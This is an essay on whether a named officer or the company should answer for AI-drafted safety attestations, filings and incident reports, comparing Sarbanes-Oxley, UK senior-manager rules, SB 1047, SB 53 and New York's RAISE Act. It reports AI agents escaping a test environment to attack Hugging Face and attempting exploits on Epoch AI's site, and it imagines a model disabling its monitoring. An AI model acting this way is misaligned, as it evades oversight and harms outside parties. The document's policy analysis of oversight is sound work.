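# Naming accountable persons for AI-assisted safety attestations, filings and incident reports

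## Safety documents, AI drafting and what it means to stand behind a document

Companies that build advanced AI systems produce a growing number of documents about whether those systems are safe, some for regulators and some for the public. Many are based on tests that no outsider can repeat, so readers have to rely on whoever vouches for the results. Some rules therefore name an accountable person, who must answer to a regulator or a court if the document is wrong. This may be a human being, whom lawyers call a natural person, or an organisation that can hold legal duties, such as a company, which lawyers call a legal person.

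Chief executives certify company accounts and engineers seal drawings on much the same principle. AI models now do some of the work behind the signature on a safety document. They draft the text, and sometimes they also run the tests and choose which results to include. People disagree about whether a named human or a company should have to stand behind such documents, and about what either could honestly claim to have checked.

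Outsiders can depend heavily on the person vouching for a document. A recent example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, let it examine how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that this had happened. The public can therefore read METR's main conclusions about risk, but not most of the evidence that persuaded METR of them.

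### Four kinds of document

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in aerospace, rail and nuclear power have long written them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, for instance that a model cannot perform some harmful task. Evidence is test results and other material, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. The evidence can be accurate and the argument bad, as when a model fails a hacking test because the testers gave it poor instructions and the developer concludes that it cannot hack. A person could truthfully vouch for those test results and still be wrong to vouch for the conclusion.

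Safety cases for AI systems also go out of date sooner. Lee and colleagues point out that in traditional engineering the justification largely holds until the next design change, whereas developers discover many of an AI model's capabilities only after training it, and a supplier may update a model without telling the company that built a product on it. Anyone who vouches for such a safety case is therefore vouching for it as of a particular date. A similar document from AI development is Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026, which includes a section on the risks of automating research and development.

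An attestation is a formal statement that something is true or has been done, made to someone entitled to rely on it. It can be a single sentence, and it often concerns another document. METR came close to making one in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, where it wrote that it "did not have any issues with Anthropic's presentation of the available evidence". It also recommended better surveys of how staff use the models, with larger samples and finer answer options. METR's statement is looser than a statutory certificate because it was published for general readers, and it covers only how Anthropic presented its evidence, not whether Anthropic's models are safe.

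A regulatory filing is a document that the law requires a company to send to a public authority. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) describes one from California, where SB 53 requires large AI developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The default schedule is every three months. Internal use covers what a company's own staff and AI agents do with its models inside the company, where no customer would see a problem.

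An incident report describes something that went wrong, usually with the causes and the remedy. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI published a 37-page technical account in August 2026 of how its agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the episode, so the report was not a filing under that law, though some incident reports are. Organisations other than the developer can also write incident reports. Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, lists on its publications page, *Our latest work*, a November 2026 report about AI agents that attempted exploits on Epoch AI's own website during another organisation's evaluation. OpenAI said in September 2026 that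 it would regularly publish reports on unexpected or unauthorised AI behaviour, and it released six at once, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI*.

### Author, approver, signer, point of contact, accountable person

People say loosely that someone is "responsible for" a document, and they may mean any of five different things.

The author produces the content. The approver decides that the document may go out. The signer is the natural person whose name is on the document and who vouches for it. The point of contact receives a regulator's questions but does not vouch for the document. The accountable person answers for the document if it is wrong. In a small organisation one person may hold all five roles, while in a large one several people usually share them.

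The 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of AI risk research supported by several governments, separates its contributors' roles in the front matter (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). Two lead writers and a writing group are the authors. An advisory panel with representatives from 30 countries gave "technical feedback only", so its members are neither authors nor approvers. A secretariat provides an email address for enquiries. The Chair, Yoshua Bengio, signed the foreword and "has ultimate responsibility" for the whole report, but the same disclaimer adds that the text does not necessarily represent the Chair's views. Bengio therefore answers for the document without promising to agree with all of it. This position is coherent, but a reader who saw only the name on the foreword might not realise it. No regulator or court enforces the arrangement, so Bengio mostly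 risks his reputation.

Corporate documents are rarely so clear. When OpenAI (2026) announced the Hugging Face incident in July, it promised a review "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". Oversight might mean that the committee had to approve the final report or that it received progress updates, but neither would make its members signers.

The difference between signer and accountable person matters most because a company can be accountable but only a human can sign for it. A company can own assets, pay a fine and defend a lawsuit, but it can read a test log or form a belief about what the log means only through the people who work there. When an authorised employee signs a filing on the company's behalf, the signature commits the company. The employee may also be signing personally, to declare their own belief, and the two signatures look identical on the page. A rule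 that requires only "a signature" doesn't specify which kind it means. California's law puts its fines, of up to $1 million per violation, on the developer.

An AI model can do as much of the author's work as people let it. It cannot sign, in the sense used here, or be the accountable person, because it is neither a natural nor a legal person. But software can displace the approver. If a company sends a document as soon as it passes automated checks, nobody has made a decision about that particular document.

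### What an attestation rule has to settle

Anyone who writes a rule requiring an attestation, whether a legislature or a company's board, makes five choices, sometimes one or two of them by omission.

The signer could be the chief executive, the head of safety, the engineer who ran the tests, or an independent auditor or evaluator. The chief executive can order a problem fixed but has probably not seen the test logs. Large organisations often deal with this by sub-certification, in which subordinates sign statements about their own parts of the work and the senior signer relies on those statements. Independent auditors and evaluators have had plenty of expertise but limited access. Anthropic says it wants to change that. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it announced that it would embed evaluators from several organisations, with access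 comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, to verify safety practices and report incidents.

The strength of a sign-off also depends on what exactly the signer states. "This summary is accurate" is a stronger statement than "I have read this summary", and "this summary is accurate and leaves out nothing important" is stronger still. A signer might instead vouch only for a procedure, by stating that the company ran the tests it had promised to run, and say nothing about the results. The scope of the statement matters too. METR wrote two reviews of Anthropic's risk section, one of the text as it stood on 27 April 2026 and one that took into account changes METR expected Anthropic to make, so a reader who cites "METR's review" needs to know which text it assessed. METR and Redwood Research, another outside research group, wrote a 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face incident,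 but OpenAI had asked them to cover only the events of 7 to 13 July.

The knowledge standard is what the signer or company must have known or checked before a false statement counts as a violation. Suppose an officer signs a statement that no model tried to switch off its monitoring during the past quarter, but one did, and the software that sorts the logs misclassified the event. Under an actual knowledge standard, the officer has not committed a violation because they didn't know about the event. Under a reasonable inquiry standard, the outcome depends on whether the officer did what a careful person in that post would have done, such as having someone read a sample of the raw logs. Under strict responsibility, the false statement is a violation regardless of what the officer knew or checked.

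AI complicates this third choice the most. As machines do more of the sorting and summarising, fewer people know anything first-hand, and it becomes easier to meet an actual-knowledge standard by accident. Strict responsibility has no such gap, but it also holds people responsible for errors that no reviewer could have found. A reasonable-inquiry standard avoids both problems only if somebody can define a reasonable inquiry into a machine's work.

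A false statement can lead to a public correction, a fine on the company or the signer, the loss of a post or professional licence, or prosecution. The effect of a fine also depends on its size relative to the payer's means. California's stricter duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and for a company just over that threshold, the maximum fine for one violation is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. The same fine would ruin most individuals unless their employer paid it.

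The rule also determines whether the signer's name is public. A regulator can keep it on file and question the signer without disclosing the name to anyone else. Publishing the name ties the signer's reputation to the document, but it also lets anyone angry about the contents identify the signer.

### How much of the work the AI does

None of these choices depends on AI in principle. How hard they are in practice depends on what the AI did, and "AI-assisted" can mean anything from a spelling check to a complete investigation. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives a scale from 0 to 5 for research tasks in general, which applies to safety documents roughly as follows.

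| Rating | Epoch AI's description, shortened | The same level in a safety document |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI not used | Staff run the tests and write every word |
| 1 | Marginal: lookups, brainstorming, polishing | AI tidies the wording of a finished draft |
| 2 | Assists: speeds up parts; a human mostly drives and reviews everything | AI drafts passages from results that staff have chosen |
| 3 | Collaborates: does large chunks under close human direction | AI runs tests that staff have specified and writes much of the draft |
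| 4 | Leads: completes most of the task from a high-level request; a human supervises and approves | AI designs and runs the tests, chooses the evidence and writes the draft; staff correct and approve it |
| 5 | Autonomous: little or no human involvement | AI does all of this and sends the document |

Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective. The scale is also limited for deciding responsibility, because it measures how much of the labour the AI does, while a regulator cares how much the AI's part affects the conclusion. An agent that only picks which five of forty test results go into a summary has done very little of the work, but it may have determined what the reader will believe. It is therefore better to call an AI contribution substantial when AI produced or selected claims, evidence or analysis that matter to the conclusion, rather than only polishing the wording. Level 1 falls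 outside that definition and level 4 falls inside it. Level 2 could fall on either side, and the only way to tell afterwards is from a provenance record, meaning the saved drafts and logs that show which parts AI produced, from what sources, and who checked them.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic estimated Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Work led by AI is level 4 on Epoch AI's scale. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none that Anthropic measured had reached level 5. These figures cover research and engineering as a whole, and the share for safety filings could be lower or higher. AI has also led safety research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that nine Claude agents ran an AI safety research project from end to end in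 April 2026.

AI also helped produce the 26% figure. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* explains that Anthropic's researchers sampled a fifth of the company's activities each week in July, and that an agent built on Claude then classified 15,000 tasks. People designed the measure the agent used. Anyone who had to attest to the figure would want to know how often the agent put a task at the wrong level, and whether it tended to rate tasks too high or too low.

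The records a company would use to assess its internal risk are in a similar state. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. A monitoring system that reviews their activity afterwards flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. Staff read about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, and software handles the rest.

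Larkmoor, a fictional company, is in much the same position. Every three months it must send a state agency a summary of the risk from its internal use of its own models. Its AI agents run the tests, choose which results to report and draft the text. A safety researcher, an engineer and a lawyer on its staff review the draft before it goes out.

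## The case for a named officer who certifies personally

Nobody signs Larkmoor's quarterly summary. If it is wrong, each of its three reviewers can truthfully say that two others also read it. Supporters of personal certification want one senior officer to sign the summary and answer for it if it is false.

### Why one name might work better than three

A company pays a fine with its shareholders' money, but the manager who skipped a test to save a week may lose nothing and may have moved to another firm by the time the regulator notices. Sally Yates, then the US deputy attorney general, relied on this reasoning in a 2015 memo that told prosecutors to focus on individuals from the start of every corporate investigation. She argued that holding individuals accountable deters future misconduct and gives companies a reason to change.

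Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, set up after a run of banking scandals, found in its 2013 report that senior bankers knew they would not be punished for what they could not see, and took care not to look. When they could not claim ignorance, they claimed that everyone had been party to the decision. The commission called this the "Murder on the Orient Express defence", after the Agatha Christie novel in which all the suspects are guilty. It recommended assigning each important responsibility to one named person.

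Paul Noon, who advises British boards, often finds organisations that have a written AI policy but no one who can say offhand who answers for a given system when it does harm (*AI Governance Is Becoming a Named Accountability*, 2026). Noon wants boards to ask, before each new use, "who is the named person who was watching it, and can they prove it?"

A senior signer can also act on what they find. If Larkmoor's researcher raises a worry in a review meeting, the others there can overrule it and leave little trace, but if the chief technology officer refuses to sign, the filing is late and somebody has to explain why to the state agency.

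All of this depends on the knowledge standard. If the law punishes only signers who knew the statement was false, the safest signer is one who has learned as little as possible, and the rule brings back the habit the commission complained about. Existing regimes handle this problem differently.

### Sarbanes-Oxley

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify each annual and quarterly report. Each officer states that they have reviewed the report and that, based on their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact, has no misleading omissions, and fairly presents the company's finances.

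The officers must also certify that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, the procedures meant to catch errors and fraud. Otherwise, an officer could protect themselves by staying ignorant. They state that they designed the controls so that people below them pass important information up, and that they have recently evaluated whether the controls work. They also state that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses, and about any fraud, however small, by staff with a significant role in the controls. An officer who has arranged not to hear bad news may therefore have signed a false statement about the controls, even if they believed every number in the accounts.

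Section 906 adds a shorter certificate with criminal penalties. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not comply faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. One who does so wilfully faces up to $5 million and up to twenty years. Under section 304, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, can make the two officers repay bonuses if misconduct leads the company to restate its accounts. It has pursued officers whom it did not accuse of misconduct.

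Sub-certification is not in the Act. Companies developed it because no chief executive can check the books of forty subsidiaries. At the end of each quarter, the finance head of each unit signs a statement that the unit's figures are right and lists any exceptions. A committee at headquarters collects the statements and follows up the exceptions, and the two top officers then sign on that basis. The commission's rules forbid the officers to have someone else sign under a power of attorney, but they may rely on their subordinates' statements.

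The first big prosecution showed the weakness of a knowledge standard. Prosecutors charged Richard Scrushy, the chief executive of the hospital company HealthSouth, with certifying false accounts, among other crimes. Five of the company's former chief financial officers pleaded guilty to their part in the fraud. Scrushy argued that they had hidden it from him, and in 2005 the jury acquitted him on every count.

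### The UK's Senior Managers regime

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime grew out of the banking commission's report. It began with banks in March 2016 and later extended to most regulated financial firms. The "certification" in its name refers to firms certifying each year that less senior staff are fit for jobs in which they could do serious harm. The part relevant here covers senior managers, and it does not depend on their signing any particular report.

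A UK financial firm needs approval from the Financial Conduct Authority or the Prudential Regulation Authority before it can appoint someone to a senior post. The application includes a statement of what that person will be responsible for. Banks and other large firms also keep a map of who holds which responsibility, so that gaps are visible. If the firm breaks a rule in one manager's area, the regulator can penalise that manager by showing that they did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in their position. This is a reasonable-inquiry standard, so not knowing about the problem protects a manager only if it was reasonable not to know.

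Parliament had at first gone further. The original legislation, in 2013, would have presumed the manager at fault unless they proved they had taken reasonable steps. The government dropped that presumption before it took effect.

The regime has already produced a case close to vouching for someone else's work. In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer platform built by a sister company, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not ensured that the bank obtained enough assurance of the supplier's readiness. TSB itself had paid £48.65 million. Abarca's fine was far smaller, but he could not pass it on to the shareholders.

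A few years ago, the regulators asked whether firms should have a separate senior post for AI, and the feedback was generally against it. According to Noon, they instead confirmed that the manager already responsible for a business area is also responsible for the AI used in it. Whoever runs retail lending is thus responsible for an AI model that helps decide who gets a loan, even though, as Noon points out, they received no new appointment letter. The regime covers the financial firm that uses the model, so a developer that sells a model to a bank is outside it.

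In July 2025 the Treasury and the two regulators proposed a reform meant to halve the regime's administrative burden, with the first rule changes planned for 2026. Firms would have more time to find a permanent replacement when a manager leaves, and the yearly fitness checks on less senior staff would move from statute to the regulators' rules. Senior managers would remain personally responsible.

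### New York's cybersecurity certificate and the federal software form

New York's Department of Financial Services supervises banks and insurers, and houses the office that will oversee AI developers under the state's RAISE Act. It already requires firms to certify by 15 April each year that they materially complied with its cybersecurity rules during the previous year, or to acknowledge that they did not. A firm that files an acknowledgement identifies the rules it did not comply with and gives a timetable for fixing the failures.

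The lawful option to admit failure is good design, because an officer who could only certify or miss the deadline would be under pressure to certify falsely. Since a 2023 amendment, both the firm's highest-ranking executive, who can spend money on a problem, and its chief information security officer, who ought to understand it, sign the certificate. They must base it on data and documents sufficient to demonstrate compliance, and the firm keeps those records for five years. However, the penalties have mostly fallen on firms. When the department fined the cruise operator Carnival $5 million in 2022, partly over improper certifications, the company paid.

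The federal government tried a broader requirement for software. From 2024, companies selling software to US agencies had to fill in a common form attesting that they followed certain secure development practices, such as protecting the systems on which they build their code. The chief executive, or a designee with authority to bind the company, signed the form, which warned that wilfully false statements could be a crime. A company could instead submit a report from an approved outside assessor. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the requirement, calling it burdensome and unproven. Agencies may still use the form, but each now decides how to check its suppliers. The requirement lasted less than two years, too short to show whether the signatures had improved security.

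### California's SB 1047

The most serious attempt to bring officer certification to advanced AI was SB 1047, a bill that California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train.

Early versions of California's SB 1047 included two certificates. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for an April hearing, a developer had to decide before training whether it could reasonably exclude the possibility that a model would have a hazardous capability, such as helping someone build a mass-casualty weapon, and certify that judgement under penalty of perjury. A developer that could not make the judgement could still train the model under safeguards, but its chief technology officer or a more senior officer then had to certify compliance every year. By the June version of the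 California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the yearly certificate was also under penalty of perjury, and the developer needed only "reasonable assurance" about the model, which the bill defined as less than full or practical certainty. A developer that made an honest mistake in its pre-training judgement was still in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it met the bill's other requirements.

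Start-ups and their investors attacked the perjury clause hardest. The start-up funder Y Combinator wrote that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, from the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, pointed out that perjury in California carries up to four years in prison and predicted that the threat would drive developers out of the state. Chris Lengerich, a start-up founder quoted in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, objected that nobody can say what a model will be able to do before training it. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* argued that leading researchers disagree about which protections against misuse are appropriate, so a development team cannot know what it is swearing to.

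The largest companies had other complaints. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes letters in which Meta and Google said the bill would deter innovation and make California an unattractive place to develop AI. Fortune (2024) quoted Daniel Jeffries, the head of an AI start-up, who did not want "a small unelected board" applying vague safety standards.

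Wiener (2024) called the jail claim a scare tactic in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (a16z is the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz). Wiener wrote that perjury requires a knowing falsehood, as on a tax return or a driving licence application, and that neither an honest mistake nor a wrong prediction about a model qualifies. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* gives the same reading of California's perjury law.

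Wiener had the stronger legal argument, but his reply also shows how little the perjury clause could cover. A certificate that an untrained model will not be dangerous is a prediction, so only a signer who disbelieved it would be lying. Perjury works much better for statements about the past, such as a claim that the company ran the tests in its own protocol. The early version of SB 1047 applied it to both kinds of statement. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an Assembly committee then proposed removing the exemption based on the pre-training judgement, and the final bill left it out.

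Wiener removed the perjury penalty in August 2024. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written by Calvin for one of the bill's sponsors, explains the change. Developers would instead send "statements of compliance" to the state attorney general, and civil penalties would apply only where a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Calvin noted that existing law on false documents submitted to public agencies still applied, so an officer who lied could have been penalized. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI came out against the bill after the amendments, arguing that AI regulation should be left to the federal government and that companies would leave California.

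The bill the legislature passed at the end of August still required the chief technology officer or a more senior officer to sign a statement every year, with the first due within 30 days of a model's first use or release. The officer had to assess what critical harms the model might cause and how likely the company's safety protocol was to fail to prevent them, even if followed. The statement also had to describe how the officer had verified compliance, including the materials they had reviewed, the testing behind the statement and the contact details of any third parties they had relied on.

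That last requirement may have been more useful than the perjury clause. The signer at a company like Larkmoor would have had either to read some of the test logs or to state in writing that they had read only an AI agent's summary. The bill's drafters were probably not thinking of AI-written evidence, but the requirement suits it well because it gives the attorney general a record of how thoroughly the signer checked. The California Legislature also wanted the lead auditor on a yearly outside audit to sign. The auditor would have had to assess, among other things, whether the company had given the senior staff responsible for compliance enough power to do the job.

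The bill set no separate penalty for the officer who signed, so the personal consequences were much weaker than one might expect from a personal certification. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, the developer could pay up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. At the $100 million threshold, those maximums were $10 million and $30 million. A false statement that led to no harm or imminent threat would have carried no civil penalty.

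Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. His main objection was that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of the risks of their use, so the veto is weak evidence for or against officer signatures. IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map* describes resistance from technology groups and some of California's members of Congress, and traces SB 53, the law now in force, to the failed bill. SB 53 does not require an officer's certificate.

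### A named officer without a personal penalty

In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments over the past two years, with no outside standard to stop them. The group's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) would make every large developer file a safety framework with a federal regulator, which would publish it, and name an officer responsible for maintaining the framework and putting it into practice. The proposal would not require a sworn certification from that officer.

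The title Chief Safety Officer comes from a companion piece of fiction, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario*, about an imaginary developer, Unicorn AI. Unicorn's framework filing names its Chief Safety Officer as the person accountable for it, and the officer is also the regulator's single point of contact. When government testers find that a model is better at hacking than Unicorn's own tests had shown, the lead examiner sends the officer a letter of findings, and Unicorn has seven days to respond. Meanwhile, Unicorn stops using the model internally, as its framework requires once a model crosses the threshold.

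The blueprint does not require the officer to certify anything personally. Penalties for knowingly false statements fall on the developer, which avoids them if it finds and corrects its own errors in good faith. Neither document explicitly gives the officer the power to stop a release. The proposal therefore keeps one benefit of naming an officer, who cannot claim that a colleague was responsible, but it does less to address the problem of managers who lose nothing when the company pays a penalty. The officer could still lose a job or reputation, which is more likely because the framework is public.

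The blueprint relies more on checking. Each quarter, developers would report how much of their AI research is automated, along with figures an examiner can audit, such as the share of the AI's unsupervised work that a human has reviewed. In the scenario, government examiners based at the company make their own estimates and compare them with the filing. An officer who knows that examiners will check the figures has a reason to get them right, whatever the penalty. Anthropic has proposed a lighter arrangement, in which the company itself certifies compliance with its own framework.

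### China's three signatures

China for a time had a rule that named several people at once. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, the country's cybersecurity standards committee, is for companies that offer services such as chatbots to the public. These companies assess their own service or hire an outside agency to do it, and submit the report when they register the service with the authorities.

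If a company did the assessment itself, at least three responsible people had to sign the report jointly. One was the company's legal representative, who acts for the company under Chinese law. Another had overall responsibility for the safety assessment and had to be the company's main manager or its head of cybersecurity. The third was responsible for the legal compliance part and had to be the main manager or the head of legal affairs. In a small company, one person could sign in two capacities, with a note saying so.

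The signers were vouching for fairly concrete checks. For example, the document required a manual check of at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of training data, at least 96% of which had to be free of the listed problems. Many of those problems were political, beginning with incitement to subvert state power, so the signatures served censorship as well as safety in the ordinary sense. Companies also had to test their models' answers with software classifiers, so part of the evidence the signers vouched for was already machine output.

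The 2024 document was meant to feed into a national standard. That standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It omits the joint-signature rule and moves the assessment methods to an appendix that is for reference only. Officials may still ask for signatures on the registration forms, which are separate from the standard.

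The newer text does keep a named person for one subject, intellectual property in training data. Under its reference methods, assessors interview that person to find out whether they understand the subject, a step that none of the American schemes has.

### Recruitment, insurance, delegation and leverage

Capable people may refuse a job that comes with a risk of prosecution. This worry is stronger for AI safety than for accounting, because few people are qualified and the standards are unsettled. Careful candidates are the most likely to refuse, which could leave the job to people who worry less about what they sign. Britain's Senior Managers regime is mildly reassuring, since banks still fill their senior posts and complaints have focused on paperwork and slow approvals. But that regime judges managers against long-established practice, and no comparable practice exists for testing new AI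 models. Until it does, a rule is fairer if the officer certifies what the company did and how the officer checked it, without predicting what the model will do.

Insurance and indemnities can also weaken the penalty. If the company promises to cover its officer's fines, shareholders are paying again and the main argument for naming an officer no longer holds. Regulators can forbid this. British firms may not pay a fine the Financial Conduct Authority imposes on one of their managers, or insure anyone against it, although insurance can still cover legal fees. In 2010 a US federal appeals court refused to let a company indemnify its executives against repaying bonuses under Sarbanes-Oxley. Prison and industry bans cannot be insured against, so Wiener's August amendments removed the one personal penalty in SB 1047 that no employer could have covered.

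Delegation is harder to prevent. Sub-certification is supposed to inform the signer, but it can also shift blame to subordinates. When the Securities and Exchange Commission sued the software company SolarWinds in 2023 over its statements about security, it also sued the company's head of security, Timothy Brown, but not the chief executive. The complaint cited sub-certifications in which Brown had vouched for security controls and on which more senior executives had relied. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024, and the commission dropped the rest in November 2025, after Brown had been a defendant for two years.

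Rules can limit this by setting a minimum rank, as SB 1047 did, or by forbidding signature by proxy, as the rules under Sarbanes-Oxley do. The software form, by contrast, let a "designee" sign. None of these rules solves the problem at the bottom of the chain, where sub-certification depends on somebody having seen the work first-hand. At Larkmoor, the engineer would be sub-certifying tests that AI agents had designed and run, so a fairly junior employee could be blamed for work they did not control.

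The last objection is that a government can put pressure on a company by threatening a named person within its reach. In 2021 Google and Apple removed an opposition voting app from their Russian stores after, according to press reports, officials threatened to prosecute their local employees. In 2024 the social network X closed its office in Brazil, saying a Supreme Court judge had threatened its legal representative with arrest. The court then blocked the service, partly because X no longer had a representative there.

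These episodes count mostly against rules that require a named person to live in the country, and the American certification schemes have no such requirement. A developer's own government can already reach the developer's senior officers. How much leverage a name adds then depends on what the person answers for. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an official prosecuting a chief executive must prove that the executive knowingly certified a noncompliant report. India's 2021 rules for large social media platforms require a chief compliance officer who lives in India and can be liable for what users post, which gives officials far more to threaten that person with.

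## The case for holding the company answerable, with outside verifiers signing

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law for developers of the most advanced AI models. All three laws place the duties and fines on the company, and none requires a company officer to certify anything. Only Illinois requires a signature, which must come from an outside auditor. A bill in Congress would apply much the same arrangement nationwide.

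### Why the company

A summary like Larkmoor's rests on the work of people who guard the model's files, run the tests, watch the agents and decide which risks to measure. None of them could vouch for all of it first-hand, and neither could a chief technology officer who signed on their behalf. Supporters of company liability think the law may as well hold the organisation that did the work directly responsible. A regulator then has to show that a statement was false, and perhaps that the company was careless, but doesn't have to work out which employee was to blame. The bankers' Orient Express defence, that no individual is to blame because everyone was party to the decision, doesn't protect the company.

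The three state laws address disasters that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. No employee could compensate the victims of such a disaster, which is one reason to hold the company answerable. A company also keeps its test logs when an officer resigns, and a court can order it to hand them over.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes California's approach as trusting the companies, which have much of the technical knowledge, to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check their claims. The approach aims to produce evidence that later laws can draw on. That aim counts against personal liability, because an officer who might be prosecuted over a sentence has a reason to leave it out.

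A named individual can also draw blame away from everyone else. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, US prosecutors charged one person, Mark Forkner, a Boeing pilot who had dealt with the aviation regulator over training for the aircraft. They accused him of misleading the regulator about the flight-control software involved in the crashes. The defence argued that Boeing's engineers had changed the software without telling him, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. The year before, Boeing had agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines and victims' families. In that settlement, prosecutors accepted that the deception was not widespread in the company and that senior managers had not helped with it. Boeing's engineers had the information the regulator needed, but the criminal case against Forkner depended on how much of it he knew.

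A long-standing objection to fining companies is that shareholders pay, as Boeing's did with the $2.5 billion. Whether holding the company answerable works therefore depends largely on how large the fines are and who checks the company's statements.

### Company duties in California and New York

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and to publish a report on each new model. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Only the state attorney general can sue over a violation.

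New York started closer to the named-officer model. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 required each developer's safety protocol to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with the legislature on changes that brought it closer to California's law. The amended text, New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops the requirement to designate senior personnel. A large developer instead gives the state a point of contact and two backups, and the state leaves their details out of its published list of developers. A company has to describe its internal governance in its framework, so it may well name a responsible executive there, but it doesn't have to.

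The amendment also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million in the 2025 version to $1 million, and for a later violation from $30 million to $3 million. The fines apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so even the higher one is at most 0.6% of a year's revenue. A developer with revenue of $50 billion would take in $3 million in about half an hour. A fine of that size might embarrass a large company, but it would be too small to matter financially to a manager deciding whether to spend another month on testing.

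New York's strictest rule on false information applies to the registration form. A developer that gives false information there can owe $1,000 for every day it fails to correct it, with no exception for honest mistakes. A wrong address is therefore treated more strictly than a wrong statement about a model's ability to help build a weapon, though the fine is much smaller.

If no officer certifies a document, the regulator depends more on insiders who know it is wrong. California's law protects employees who work on catastrophic risk and report a danger. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes similar protections in Illinois's SB 315. The Illinois law also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the employee who reported every month, and report to officers and directors every quarter, excluding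 anyone the complaint implicates. The quarterly report partly serves the purpose of the Sarbanes-Oxley certificate on internal controls, since a director who has received it can't later claim that nobody mentioned the problem. New York's amended text has no whistleblower provision.

Other states may follow the same pattern. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Utah state representative Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill under which AI companies would publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems.

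### An error that nobody noticed

Suppose Larkmoor releases a new model and an AI agent drafts the public report on it. According to the report, the model completed 3 of 30 tasks in a hacking test, but the true figure is 13. The testing software crashed during ten of the tasks, and the agent counted them as failures even though the model finished them on a second run. Three reviewers find the draft clear and plausible, and none of them opens the logs.

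In New York the figure is probably a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, because the law covers cyberattacks by a model acting without human oversight. The law exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. Larkmoor could easily show good faith, since nobody knew the figure was wrong, but it would have more trouble showing that the statement was reasonable. The state's lawyers would ask whether anyone had compared the draft with the logs, whether Larkmoor had seen its agents make this kind of mistake before, and how long a check would have taken. An engineer could have checked thirty tasks in an afternoon, so Larkmoor would probably lose. If the figure had summarised two million transcripts, a careful company might have checked only a sample, and a mistake outside the sample could be excusable.

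California has the same exception. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no court has yet applied its version, and the state has not defined what counts as a reasonable check of an AI's work.

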